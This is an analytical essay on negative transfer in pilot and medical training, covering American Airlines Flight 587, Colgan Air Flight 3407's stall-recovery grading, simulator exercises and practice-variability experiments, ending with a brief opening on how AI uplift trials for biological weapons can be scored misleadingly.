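| | Exercise, as repeated in 2002 | Flight 587 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ahead | Boeing 747 | Boeing 747 |
| Altitude | 2,000–2,500 feet | about 2,300 feet |
| Speed | about 240 knots | about 240 knots |
| Bank at the start | typically 20° left | 23° left |
| First effect of the wake | roll of about 10° | would have rolled it about 10° |
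| Second effect | roll past 90° the other way | none |
| Controls | dead at first | worked immediately |

The first officer's own sessions may have differed in altitude, speed and bank. His wheel and pedal inputs immediately rolled the aircraft sharply right. If he was expecting a violent roll in the opposite direction, he may have mistaken this for the second half of the upset he had practised.

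### The board's conclusions

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was "the in-flight separation ..." (the tail fin). The first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs" created loads "beyond ultimate design", which broke it off. The board said that "characteristics of the Airbus A300-600 rudder system design" and elements of American's pilot training course, the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, contributed to these inputs.

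The board states as fact that the classes encouraged pilots to use rudder to help control roll, and that the first officer tended to overreact to wake turbulence. It says only that the simulator exercise "could have caused" him to have an exaggerated view of wake turbulence, associate it with aggressive recovery techniques, and develop control strategies that would produce a surprising response in flight.

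The design of the rudder system could explain the first officer's inputs without any influence from the simulator. At 135 knots, full rudder takes 4 inches of pedal travel and 65 pounds of force. At 250 knots it takes 1.2 inches and 32 pounds, and the pedal doesn't move until the force reaches 22 pounds, so only 10 pounds separate no rudder from full rudder. These were the lightest pedal forces of any airliner the board compared, and American had not taught its pilots that pedal travel shrinks with speed. The board thought it equally possible that the first officer intended to apply full rudder or that he intended to apply less and reached full rudder by accident.

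The staff's draft listed the training first, but a majority of the board voted to put the rudder design first. Two members opposed the change, including Carol Carmody, who objected that it played down the training's part in the pilot's actions, as Learmount reports in *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*.

Later accounts sometimes leave out these distinctions. *Flight Simulator Fidelity, Training Transfer, and the Role of Instructors* (Myers, Starr and Mullins, 2018), a literature review, states that both contributing factors relate to simulator training and its realism. This omits the aircraft's design and makes the case look like much stronger evidence about simulators than it is.

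### Rudder use before the simulator sessions

A captain who had flown Boeing 727s with the first officer told investigators about an earlier encounter with wake turbulence. The first officer had pushed the pedals rapidly left and right, "1-2-3, about that fast", and apparently all the way. The captain thought the engine had failed. When he asked about it, the first officer insisted that the training programme had told him to use rudder that way. The captain replied that the programme meant lower speeds. The dates matter:

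- March 1997: the first officer attends the classes.
- 31 August to 2 September 1997: the trip on which the captain saw him use the rudder.
- November 1997: his first simulator session in the programme.
- November 1998, November 1999 and December 2000: further simulator sessions.
- November 2001: the accident.

He already had the habit before the simulator exercise, so the exercise can't have started it. The classes are more likely to have done so, since he cited the programme himself. The booklet he received said that at high angles of attack, when the wing meets the air steeply, as it does near a stall, the rudder "becomes the most effective roll control". Its guidance on wake turbulence listed rudder for such conditions. He may have remembered the instruction and forgotten when it applied. Or he may always have flown this way, and the programme gave him a justification.

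The captain's account has weaknesses. He made no report at the time, and investigators heard his account more than four years later. The flight engineer on the same trip recalled a discussion about flying skills and a passing comment from the captain, but no violent yawing. The engineer did remember the first officer abandoning another approach because of a minor wake encounter. The captain also said that he had never seen another pilot use the pedals this way, and colleagues otherwise described the first officer as smooth and excellent.

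The exercise could still have strengthened the habit. He went through it in up to four annual rounds of training, and it showed wake turbulence turning an A300 on its side, although the NTSB knew of no heavy airliner that had lost control in this way. But on the day of the accident, he did not use the rudder in the first wake. If the simulator had taught him an automatic response to wake turbulence, it should have appeared then too. The board suggests that he reacted more strongly to the second wake because the aircraft was already banked. That is plausible, but it would mean that the wake alone did not trigger the response.

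### Airbus and American

Airbus blamed the training and American pointed to the aircraft. Both had documents from before the accident to support them.

In August 1997, Airbus, two Boeing divisions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent joint comments to American. They called the programme "excellent" but objected to its "excessive emphasis" on using the rudder for roll control. Airbus's chief test pilot had already written to colleagues that simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles". American's own manager of technical flight operations had warned in May that the teaching was "exceptionally dangerous" and that the simulator sessions were very likely to give pilots false confidence.

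American replied that it did not teach "rudder first" or "rudder only". It added a segment to its training video warning pilots to apply the rudder smoothly and in small amounts. At the public hearing, its A300 standards manager testified that the programme was never meant as training for turbulence. He also said that no pilot would have expected so little pedal movement to produce full rudder, and that pilots assumed the system limiting rudder travel would protect the structure.

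RVS's *American Airlines Flight 587, A300-B4, In-Flight Break-up, New York, November 2001* goes too far in describing the accident as coming "as if foreseen". The 1997 letters mainly warned that using rudder near stall speed could cause a loss of control. They did not predict that alternating inputs would break the fin at 240 knots, although the American manager did mention oscillations caused by the pilot. The letters show that experts thought the exercise was a poor guide to the aircraft, but not that it changed what this first officer did.

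### What one accident can establish

Proving negative transfer here would require knowing how the same first officer would have flown without the training, which nobody can observe. Investigators reconstructed the pedal movements, compared the simulator with the aircraft, and found a plausible way that a habit from the simulator could have carried over to the aircraft. This was enough reason to change the exercise, since making it more realistic took little effort and the possible harm was enormous. But it doesn't show how often the exercise produced such a habit, or whether it did in this case.

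A better test would randomly assign pilots to the old exercise, a corrected version or classroom teaching alone. Each pilot would then face an unexpected wake-like roll in a specially equipped aircraft, with a safety pilot ready to take over, while researchers recorded pedal inputs. If the pilots who did the old exercise used more rudder than the others, that would be direct evidence of negative transfer.

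### Evidence that simulator training helps

*Simulation Can Be Habit Forming* (Ranaudo, 2018) describes research by NASA and the aerospace company Calspan on recovery from upsets, and the results support simulator training in general. Calspan has a Learjet whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft, so pilots feel real forces while a safety pilot watches. Pilots who first trained in a ground simulator did better when they met upsets in the Learjet and consistently better on their final evaluation flights.

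Ground training alone did not bring pilots to a satisfactory standard, whereas those trained in the Learjet developed a successful recovery strategy. Ranaudo attributes the shortfall to missing motion cues. He gives no scores or group sizes. Calspan conducted the research with its own aircraft and also offers upset training. Still, the result is better evidence about the average effect of simulator training than one accident. It is also compatible with the accident, because practice can help pilots with most upsets while one badly designed exercise teaches a dangerous response to a particular situation.

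### Changes to training and simulators

American Airlines changed the exercise after the accident. The instructor now put the simulated aircraft at an unusual angle, froze it, discussed the situation and then handed over the controls. Instructors no longer told pilots that they were behind a heavy jet. In 2003 the airline taught all its A300 pilots about the rudder's sensitivity and the danger of alternating inputs. A training guide by manufacturers and airlines added a similar warning in 2004.

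The NTSB also asked the FAA to set standards for upset training that would avoid teaching the wrong thing. It suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be safer for teaching awareness because they are less likely to convey false information. The suggestion is reasonable for lessons about when not to use the rudder, but a screen can't teach a pilot to recognize an upset by feel. Myers and colleagues found studies both for and against the idea that realism improves transfer.

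The binding rules followed the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, whose captain responded wrongly to a stall warning. Congress then directed the FAA to make airlines teach recovery from stalls and upsets in simulators, which American had introduced voluntarily. Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply. Simulators used for full stalls must meet new modelling standards, and test pilots who have stalled the aircraft, or a similar one, must evaluate them. Airlines may use simulators without the upgrade only for practising the approach to a stall. FAA guidance from 2017 also warns against using a simulator for upset training if it responds differently from the aircraft. Ranaudo wrote a year before the deadline, so he couldn't assess whether the rules have worked.

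These standards address a gap that existed when American designed its exercise. The FAA checked simulators against flight recordings, but manufacturers had supplied none for such extreme angles, and each airline decided whether its own simulator was accurate enough. Recordings of full stalls are still scarce. One substitute, StallBox, adds a model of how a similar type of aircraft would behave, based on existing engineering data. Pilots who tested it disagreed about details such as how much the aircraft should shake, but thought the general approach was feasible. Their approval is useful, but it is expert judgement rather than a comparison with the real aircraft in a stall.

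## Stall recovery graded by how little altitude is lost

American Airlines' wake-turbulence exercise may have taught a dangerous response even though it was not scored. In stall training, by contrast, examiners at US airlines graded pilots on how little altitude they lost. An aircraft usually has to lose altitude to recover from a stall, so this rewarded the wrong priority, and the FAA later told airlines not to use a fixed limit on altitude loss.

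### What a stall is

A stall is a drop in the wing's lift, not an engine failure. A wing produces lift as long as air flows smoothly over it. Smooth flow depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle, the flow breaks up, lift falls, drag rises and the pilot loses some control over roll. Stalls often happen at low speed because a slow wing needs a steeper angle to hold the aircraft up.

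To recover, the pilot has to reduce the angle of attack by pushing the control column forward. The nose drops, and the aircraft loses altitude and gains speed. Engine power can help, but it can't replace lowering the nose.

Many airliners have a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column before the wing stalls. Some also have a stick pusher, which pushes the column forward if the angle of attack keeps increasing. For decades airline pilots practised only the approach to a stall, recovering as soon as the warning began.

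### The altitude rule

According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the FAA's test standards required airline pilots to recover from an approach to a stall with minimal loss of altitude. The standards had previously limited the loss to 100 feet, in line with the limits for tasks such as instrument approaches, where holding altitude is part of the goal.

Colgan Air, a regional airline, still taught its pilots to stay within 100 feet of the assigned altitude. Some of its examiners said they would fail anyone who strayed further, while others treated the figure as a description of minimal altitude loss.

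In July 2010 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, *Possible Misinterpretation of the Practical Test Standards (PTS) Language*. A survey of training programmes had found that some wrongly stressed maintaining altitude during stall recovery or had chosen their own limit in feet. The FAA explained that the standards' phrase "minimal loss of altitude" was meant to allow for the aircraft's weight, bank angle, starting altitude and other conditions. It said that pilots would probably lose some altitude when they reduced the angle of attack, so examiners should not set a fixed limit in advance.

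The word "misinterpretation" is a little unfair to the airlines, since the FAA's own standards had once contained the 100-foot limit. The alert also encouraged them to change but did not require it. Five months earlier, the NTSB had concluded that such alerts were ineffective for critical safety information because nobody had to check or document what airlines did about them.

### Passing the test with the nose held up

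Altitude loss is a reasonable proxy for some of what an examiner wants to assess. A pilot who reacts late usually loses more altitude, and near the ground even a small loss can matter. Altitude loss is also easy to read off an instrument.

But during the approach to a stall, the wing still produces enough lift to fly, so a pilot can often recover by adding power and letting the aircraft accelerate. When the NTSB watched such recoveries in a simulator of the Bombardier Q400, a twin-engine turboprop, the pilots started with the nose 7 to 10 degrees up and needed no large control movements. Altitude changes ranged from a loss of 50 feet to a gain of about 120 feet. That gain would have exceeded a strict 100-foot limit, even though one of the two pilots was Colgan's lead instructor for the aircraft.

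Suppose an examiner fails anyone who loses more than 100 feet. One pilot lowers the nose firmly at the first vibration, loses 150 feet and fails. Another adds full power, keeps the nose 8 degrees up, loses 40 feet and passes. In a full stall, the first pilot's technique works but the second pilot's may not, because drag is so high that the engines may not accelerate the aircraft. Full power at low speed can also push the nose further up if the engines are mounted under the wings.

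This didn't require anyone to game the test deliberately. An instructor who wanted students to pass would teach the technique that lost the least altitude, and the students would practise it in good faith. The FAA's survey is evidence that some training programmes had come to teach recovery this way, although the alert doesn't include the number.

### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Q400 was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions, which makes the stick shaker activate at a higher speed. They had not raised their landing speed to match, and were using 118 knots instead of 138.

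The aircraft slowed from about 180 knots to 131 in roughly 20 seconds, and neither pilot reacted to the warnings on the speed display. The stick shaker then activated and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The wing had not stalled, and the aircraft still had enough speed to recover.

Within a second the captain pulled the column back. He added less than full power. The nose rose, the wing stalled and the aircraft rolled 45 degrees to the left, then back to the right. About seven seconds after the first warning, the stick pusher pushed the column forward. It activated three times, and each time the captain pulled against it, which took 80 pounds of force at first and then a steady 66. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which made the stall harder to recover from. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the first warning, killing all 49 people aboard and one on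 the ground.

When the pusher activated a second time, the nose was one degree below the horizon, but the angle of attack was about 21 degrees. The aircraft was falling, so the air met the wing from below. A pilot who judges a stall by where the nose points can therefore stop lowering it too soon.

### What the NTSB found

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker. It listed four contributing factors:

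- the crew's failure to monitor their speed
- their failure to follow the rule against unnecessary conversation at low altitude
- the captain's failure to manage the flight effectively
- Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions

Neither stall training nor the altitude rule is on this list. The full report says that the captain's inputs were "inconsistent with his training and were instead consistent with startle and confusion". The crew should have recovered if they had properly applied their training.

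The NTSB did criticize that training, which it said conformed to standard industry practice. It had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall and did not cover recovery from a full one. The report identifies three gaps that might explain the captain's confusion:

- Pilots never practised with the icing switch on, so they had not experienced the earlier warning it produces.
- They knew in advance which stall exercises were coming.
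- They flew the exercises by hand, so they had never had the autopilot disconnect as the warning began.

The NTSB said that training pilots to hold altitude with power "may negatively affect" what they do in a full stall, and that the captain added power in "an apparent attempt to maintain altitude". It did not say that the grading rule made him pull back.

### Did the altitude rule contribute?

Two later articles link the crash more closely to the old way of teaching, though neither is evidence of why this captain pulled back. AIN (2012), an aviation news outlet, presented the FAA's revised guidance as a change in attitudes to stall training after accidents such as this one. An article in Twin & Turbine says that before 2012 pilots would "power out of a stall" in jets with minimal altitude loss.

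In the online forum thread *Final NTSB report on Colgan/CO 3407*, one pilot said that a pull of 1.5 g was too hard to count as holding altitude. Another replied that simulator exercises required considerable back pressure to keep the nose up once power was applied.

The NTSB's simulator tests don't support that reply for the Q400, where the recovery needed forward pressure. Colgan's pilots described balancing forward and backward pressure to keep the nose where they wanted it, so a pilot repeating the exercise from habit should have pulled much less than the captain did.

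The captain's previous training fits the altitude explanation better. He had flown the Beech 1900 at another airline, Gulfstream International, and the instructions for its stall exercises said "DO NOT lower or allow the nose to fall". A pilot who had learned this might resist when a stick pusher lowered the nose for him. But the NTSB also records that pilots tend to hold some pressure against the pusher during preflight checks on the ground, which the captain had done in an earlier aircraft. That habit could also have contributed, regardless of any rule about altitude.

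The NTSB also considered whether he was reacting to a stall of the tail, which ice can cause. The crew had seen a NASA video that taught pilots to pull back and reduce flaps in that situation. The board thought it unlikely that he was attempting this, because the aircraft showed none of the signs described in the video and he did not complete the procedure.

Other pilots' reactions provide mixed evidence on whether the altitude rule caused the captain's response. After the crash, another Colgan crew was approaching Burlington, Vermont, when their stick shaker activated unexpectedly, also because of the icing switch. The captain pushed forward, applied full power and recovered. However, she was already flying by hand, and the crash may have made her more alert to stalls. FlightGlobal reported that Tom Haueter, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, said he had never seen a pilot react to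 a stall as the captain who crashed did. If the altitude rule alone could produce this reaction, it would probably be more common, since so many airlines trained their pilots the same way.

But the NTSB report describes similar behaviour in two other crashes. In 2004 the crew of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701 stalled at 41,000 feet and pulled back harder each time the stick pusher activated. In 1996 the crew of an Airborne Express DC-8 added power after a stall but did not lower the nose. These cases make a shared training problem more plausible, although startled pilots might react this way even if they had never been trained to hold altitude.

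Grades from the captain's stall exercises could have shown whether examiners had rewarded him for holding the nose up. Colgan destroyed its paper grading forms after recording that a pilot had completed a course, so investigators never saw his. On the remaining evidence, startle is the better explanation for his first pull. The altitude rule may have made it harder for him to accept that he had to lower the nose, but this is much less certain.

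### The revised guidance

The FAA changed its advice in August 2012 with Advisory Circular 120-109, *Stall and Stick Pusher Training*. It made reducing the angle of attack the most important response to a stall and told examiners not to grade recovery against a fixed altitude loss. The FAA replaced the circular in November 2015 with 120-109A, *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training*, and amended the new circular in January 2017. Its website lists the amended version as active.

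The current circular gives this order for most aircraft:

1. Disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle.
2. Lower the nose until the stall warning stops.
3. Level the wings.
4. Adjust power as needed.
5. Retract the speed brakes.
6. Return to the intended flight path.

Colgan's old exercise started with holding altitude and adding power. The new procedure is also the same for an approaching stall and a full one, so a frightened pilot doesn't have to work out which one it is before acting. In one demonstration, pilots recover with the engines at idle, to show them that lowering the nose is enough to end the stall.

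Examiners now judge whether the pilot recognizes the approaching stall promptly, applies the procedure correctly and stays within the aircraft's limits, instead of scoring only the altitude lost. This leaves more to the examiner's judgement but makes it harder to pass with the wrong technique. The circular also tells instructors that a repeated stall warning may mean the pilot was too rough with the controls or cared more about saving altitude than about recovering.

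Altitude still matters without the fixed limit. The examiner must consider whether the pilot used the available speed and power effectively. At high altitude, a good recovery may take several thousand feet.

The new test still has the weakness that it only measures how pilots handle a warning they expect. The FAA recommends using surprise in training, with care, but says examiners should not use it in a test. That is fair to pilots, who need to know what they are being tested on, but the Colgan captain had also passed a test in which he expected the warning.

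### Simulating a stalled aircraft

Airlines had avoided teaching full stalls in simulators partly because the simulators were unreliable beyond the stall warning. Engineers can extrapolate from flight data at smaller angles of attack, where an aircraft responds fairly predictably, but not past the stall, where it may roll or pitch abruptly.

When the Airborne Express aircraft stalled before its crash, it went into large rolls and its nose dropped suddenly. The airline's simulator sank with its nose high in a stall, without the large rolls or sudden nose drop. The NTSB listed this difference as a contributing cause and asked the FAA in 1997 to improve such simulators. The FAA replied in 1999 that collecting stall data would be costly and dangerous, and that the data would be of doubtful accuracy. By 2010 the NTSB considered this objection outdated, because NASA and Boeing had built a model,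 largely from wind-tunnel tests, that reproduced real stalls reasonably well.

During the Colgan investigation, a pilot in a Q400 simulator deliberately pulled the nose up to 30 degrees after the stall warning. When the pusher activated, the others in the simulator couldn't tell whether the pilot or the pusher was moving the column. The operator also said the simulator couldn't reproduce what happens when a pilot fights the pusher, so practising this in the simulator could have given pilots a false idea of what would happen next.

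The FAA's new standards for full-stall training, published in 2016, also apply to older simulators. For aircraft with a stick pusher, the FAA wants evidence that the pusher activates at the right speed and with the right force. It also suggests that future simulators vary the stall at random, since no two real stalls are alike. This would help prevent a simulator-specific habit, because pilots couldn't rely on memorizing one simulated stall.

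### Has pilots' behaviour changed?

The FAA's guidance says that some pilots may need to "unlearn" earlier procedures, but it reports no measurements of how pilots respond to stalls before and after the change. According to the guidance, most instructors say that pilots usually pull back when they first feel the stick pusher, whatever they learned in class. A Colgan examiner had similarly estimated that about 75 percent of pilots tried to override the pusher in the simulator.

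These are impressions rather than counts, but they suggest that telling pilots about the new priority is not enough. The FAA therefore recommends repeating the exercise until the pilot lets the pusher lower the nose. Airlines don't grade this exercise, so they could miss pilots who start pulling back again months later.

A simulator study would be a better test of the new grading rule than accident statistics. Stall crashes are rare, and several other things changed at US airlines after the Colgan crash, including the minimum flight hours for new pilots, which generally rose to 1,500. Researchers could randomly assign pilots to the old altitude limit or the new criteria, give both groups the same amount of practice, and later surprise them with a stall warning as the autopilot disconnects. The simulator already records the column's position, so researchers could compare how quickly each group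 pushed it forward.

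## Rehearsed emergencies and habits reported from simulators

Airline pilots often know which emergency they are about to rehearse, as the Colgan captain did in his stall tests, so a good result may show only that they know the exercise. Instructors and trainees blame several bad habits on such predictable practice, and a few experiments have tested whether less predictable practice works better.

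### Ten experts' recollections

Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety‐Critical Professions*, interviewed ten training experts, seven from commercial aviation and one each from military aviation, shipping and health care. The researchers had found only about a dozen recent studies of negative transfer, most of them done in laboratories and of little relevance to airline pilots. The experts had no data either. All of them said that the effects of their training are not commonly measured, partly because much of it is compulsory anyway.

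The researchers chose interviewees from their own professional network, each with more than 15 years as an instructor. They took notes instead of recording the interviews, then asked the experts to check the notes, which makes misquotation less likely but can't correct a faulty memory. They also explained negative transfer before asking for examples of it. Interviews like these can turn up plausible cases but can't show how common they are.

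### Aborting a take-off within a second

Every airliner take-off has a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilots can still stop on the runway, but above it they have to continue. One expert said that pilots had practised engine failures before V1 so often that aborting became automatic, and that examiners checked whether they responded within one second.

The expert said that 90 percent of pilots who had a burst tyre in real life also aborted the takeoff. The expert considered this wrong because a burst tyre halves the braking capacity, so the aircraft can never stop before the end of the runway.

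The 90 percent figure is one expert's recollection, and the paper gives no source for it and no number of pilots. It also doesn't report how pilots without the drill would have reacted. They too might have wanted to stop after a loud bang during take-off.

"Never" is also too strong, because aborting with half the braking force is dangerous close to V1 but can be safe at lower speeds. If the brakes provide all the stopping force, halving it doubles the stopping distance. But stopping distance also grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft with half its braking at 71 percent of V1 needs about the same distance as one with full braking at V1.

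The concern about the drill is still reasonable, because pilots will pass if they stop at any bang but may miss the one-second limit if they pause to work out what happened. Instructors could mix burst tyres with engine failures in the same session and grade the pilot's decision as well as the speed.

### A soft landing with the wrong technique

Just before touchdown, pilots raise the nose to slow the descent, a maneuver called the flare. A pilot who flares too late lands hard. In a simulator of a fully loaded Boeing 737-900, one expert had learned to avoid this by touching down with the engines still producing power. He later learned that if the power is above a certain limit and the real aircraft bounces, the system retracts the spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift after touchdown) and the aircraft starts flying again.

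This is the clearest example the experts gave of scoring only the outcome. With the burst tyre, pilots apply a practised response to a different emergency, and the result can expose the mistake. Here the pilot is doing the task he practised and the result is good, so an examiner who looks only at how softly the aircraft touches down would give the landing full marks. The same expert warned that instructors often overlook inappropriate habits because they consider only the outcome.

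More practice might not reveal the problem either. If one in fifty of these landings bounces, a trainee who makes twenty has a 67 percent chance of never seeing a bounce. Checking engine power at touchdown would reveal the technique on the first landing.

The expert didn't say whether the simulator also retracts the spoilers after a bounce. If it doesn't, the trick is a simulator-specific habit. If it does, the trick is bad technique in both the simulator and the aircraft, and the grading missed it.

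### Practising with a stand-in

The medical expert described an anaesthetic drug that is hard to dissolve. Preparing it takes about 15 ampoules and several people. Trainees had practised with a simple salt solution, which one person could prepare in time to save the patient. When staff needed the drug in a real emergency, one person couldn't prepare all 15 ampoules. Staff now practise this only when they have expired medicine, and the expert thinks it is better not to train the skill at all than to practise it with a substitute.

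One incident doesn't support such a general conclusion. Trainees may have learned the order of the steps well with the salt solution. The harmful lesson was that one person is enough, and an instructor could correct that by having trainees call for help or by using a harmless powder that dissolves just as slowly.

Time limits can also make an exercise unrealistic. One pilot decided in the simulator to divert to a distant airport near the coast. The instructor agreed this was the right choice, but asked him to land at a small site in the mountains because time was running out. The pilot thought this could have taught him that the less safe option was a good one, though he didn't say that it had.

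### Bad habits reported by surgical residents

Surgical trainees have similar worries. In *Residents' perceptions of simulation as a clinical learning approach*, Walsh, Garg and colleagues (2017) interviewed 11 surgical residents and one gastroenterology resident taking a course in colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The course included eight hours of supervised practice on a virtual-reality simulator. The researchers interviewed each resident before the course, just after it, and four to six weeks later, when the residents had worked on patients.

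The residents thought that simulation could ingrain "bad habits". One compared it to learning to drive in a video game, where a way of turning that works in the game may not work on a real road. But the resident said this before the course began, and nobody in the group had done an endoscopy. All of them had used other kinds of simulation, so the remark may reflect experience, though not with this simulator.

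After working on patients, the same resident said the simulator had created expectations that were sometimes wrong and that one could feel "trapped" by them. This is closer to a report of negative transfer, but it doesn't identify a mistake the resident made. Three of the paper's four quotations about the risks of simulation come from this resident, although Walsh and colleagues write that several residents worried about false confidence.

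The course gave no grades, so pressure to score well is unlikely to have caused any bad habits the residents may have picked up there. Walsh and colleagues did not measure the residents' performance, and they leave the question of whether the concern is justified to future research.

### A failure that exists only in simulators

Airbus objected to one particular exercise in *The Adverse Effects of Unrealistic Simulator Scenarios*, an article in its magazine *Safety first #28* (2019). The exercise involves pitot tubes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers subtract the surrounding air pressure from this to calculate airspeed. Airbus aircraft have three separate systems for doing so. The exercise goes as follows:

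1. During a climb, the instructor completely blocks two of the three tubes at nearly the same time, which traps the pressure inside them.
2. The surrounding pressure falls as the aircraft climbs, so both blocked systems show the same, increasingly excessive speed.
3. The flight-control system rejects the speed that differs from the other two, which is the correct one.
4. When the false speed exceeds the aircraft's limit, an automatic protection against flying too fast raises the nose. The pilots can't prevent this even by pushing the stick fully forward.
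5. The crew learns to switch off two of the three systems, which puts the controls into a backup mode and lets the pilots take over.

According to Airbus, nobody has reported such a failure in service. Real blockages don't begin at the same moment or stay identical, so the measured speeds would differ and the aircraft would switch to the backup mode automatically. As in American Airlines' wake-turbulence exercise, the pilots' controls stop working for a reason that exists only in the simulator.

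Airbus thinks the exercise teaches crews to stay passive when they should be following the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It also fears that pilots will remember the uncontrollable climb and stop trusting the automatic protections. Airbus quotes a more favourable article from an online aviation magazine, which said the exercise at least makes pilots think quickly about disabling the protections to regain control.

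Airbus is well placed to judge whether the failure can occur, but it is less neutral about pilots' trust in its own protections. It reports no measurements of pilots who did the exercise, and it bases its belief that many have done it on questions from airlines and the magazine article. Blocking only the inlets of two tubes is a good alternative. Ice crystals typically cause this blockage in real flight, making the indicated speed drop abruptly. Since crews can practise this more realistic version of the same problem, Airbus's decision to remove the old exercise from simulators seems sensible even without proof of harm.

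### Flying past stall warnings

The experts disagreed about how pilots should practise recovering from a full stall. A pilot who flies into the stall has to ignore warnings that would call for an immediate response in real flight. Two aviation experts saw no problem with this if the instructor explains the difference. Three others feared the exercise would teach pilots to ignore stall warnings, and one of them was particularly concerned about doing it straight after a lesson on preventing stalls. The researchers had interviewed the two unconcerned experts together, so their opinions may not be independent.

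The medical expert described another approach, in which the instructor makes a mistake, often without the students knowing, and then hands the patient over to them. The students practise recovering from the emergency without having to cause it.

*Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022) tested the stall dispute on 40 pilots from one airline. Each pilot practised for 30 minutes, making 12 recoveries from various stages of a stall. Half flew the aircraft to each stage themselves, in most cases going past earlier warnings. For the other half, the warning came as soon as the instructor unpaused the simulation. Both groups then faced a surprise warning that they were about to hit the ground, a surprise stall and a false stall alarm.

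The researchers expected the pilots who had flown past warnings to respond more slowly to alarms, but found no significant difference. Both groups improved on nearly every measure of stall recovery. The pilots who had flown past warnings felt more time pressure during the surprise ground warning and the surprise stall. They also seemed better at recognizing stalls, but this difference was not statistically significant.

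This experiment therefore gives little support to the experts' worry. But with 20 pilots in each group, it could have missed a modest effect, and half an hour of practice can't show what happens after years of annual sessions. Landman and colleagues recommend both flying into stalls, to learn the signs, and surprise stalls, to practise quick responses.

### Expected and unexpected emergencies

In a 2013 study, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether airline training prepares pilots for emergencies they don't expect. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the study, in which 18 captains and first officers in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator faced emergencies both as they had practised them in training and in unexpected versions.

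Aviation Week's *NASA: Airline Pilot Training Regimen May Be Too Predictable* reports that the pilots' responses suggested recurrent training does not build skill in handling unexpected but realistic problems. This is a good reason not to rely on tests that repeat the training exercise. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the result isn't evidence of negative transfer. Surprise makes any emergency harder, and these pilots might have done worse without their training.

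An experiment at Delft University of Technology compared two ways of training pilots for failures. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft that most of them didn't know well. Each made 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. For the other ten, the order and timing of the failures varied, as did the wind. Before each new pair of runs, they knew only that something would go wrong.

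In the final test, an engine lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few pilots. But the varied group had taken longer to identify the failures during practice. An instructor who graded the practice runs on speed of diagnosis would therefore have preferred predictable practice, even though it led to far fewer successful landings.

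The groups did not differ in a separate surprise test with a faulty speed display. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught pilots more about the failures they had practised, without making them better at handling surprises in general. The researchers tested everyone shortly after practice in the same simulator, so it is unknown whether the advantage would last or carry over to a real aircraft.

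### Too little variety and too much

Practice can also be too varied, according to Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022) in *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability*. They paid 76 volunteers to play Space Fortress, a computer game developed for research on learning complex skills. Players flew a spaceship around a fortress while dodging its shots and firing back. They also had to destroy three types of mines, each with a different sequence of keys.

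Everyone had the same basic training in flying and shooting. The researchers then divided the volunteers into three groups, balanced by age, sex and gaming experience, for nine sessions of mine practice. All groups met the same number of each type of mine, but in a different order:

| Variety | Sessions 1–3 | Sessions 4–6 | Sessions 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | type 1 only | type 2 only | type 3 only |
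| Medium | type 1; type 2; both | type 3; types 1 and 3; types 2 and 3 | all three types |
| High | all three types | all three types | all three types |

By the last session, the low-variety group needed a median of 4 seconds to destroy a mine, about 2 seconds less than the other groups. But the low-variety players always knew which procedure was coming, so they had never had to choose between procedures. When a test mixed all three types, they were slower than the high-variety group (p = 0.020) and made more mistakes on the first step than both other groups.

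The researchers then added a new mine that required players to skip a step of a procedure they knew. This time the high-variety group made more errors than the low-variety group (p = 0.017). Landman and colleagues suggest that these players had concentrated on choosing the right procedure and learned the steps less well.

The evidence that variety can be too high is the weaker of the two findings, because the low-variety group's training accidentally prepared them for the test. Every group also trained on a decoy mine that required only the final key, and destroying the new mine in the test meant combining the first step for type 1 with that final key. The low-variety group had spent three sessions on just type 1 and the decoy. Landman and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

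The other finding is also modest. The report's summary says that the low-variety group was significantly slower than both other groups in the mixed test, but the detailed results show no reliable difference from the medium-variety group (p = 0.183). A week later, the groups did not differ significantly in how they handled the mines. The researchers also concede that comparing three trained groups doesn't strictly test negative transfer.

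They advise starting with repetition and adding variety later. This fits the Delft experiment, where the varied group flew each failure twice in a row, with an explanation between runs. But the medium-variety group in Space Fortress followed roughly this plan and did not clearly beat both other groups on any test.

The volunteers played at home, partly because of Covid-19, with a 50-euro prize for the best test results in each group. Six of the 76 dodged fewer than five of the fortress's shots, compared with an average of about 37. They were evidently not flying around the fortress as instructed, which the mine scores alone would not have shown. Nobody knows whether they neglected the flying to win the prize or because they had lost interest. Landman and colleagues excluded their results because neglecting the flying left them more attention for the mines, which gave them an unfair advantage.

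## Earning points in AI uplift trials without gaining the ability

Scores in AI uplift trials can mislead, much like the mine scores of the Space Fortress players who neglected their flying. Volunteers with and without an AI system often do a task that ends in a written plan or a computer file. Graders score what the volunteers hand in, and may give some points for work that would not help anyone carry out the task.

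Many published trials concern biological and chemical weapons, because AI companies want to know whether their models could help someone make them. The volunteers only write plans, so graders must judge whether an untested plan would work.

### OpenAI's 2024 biology study

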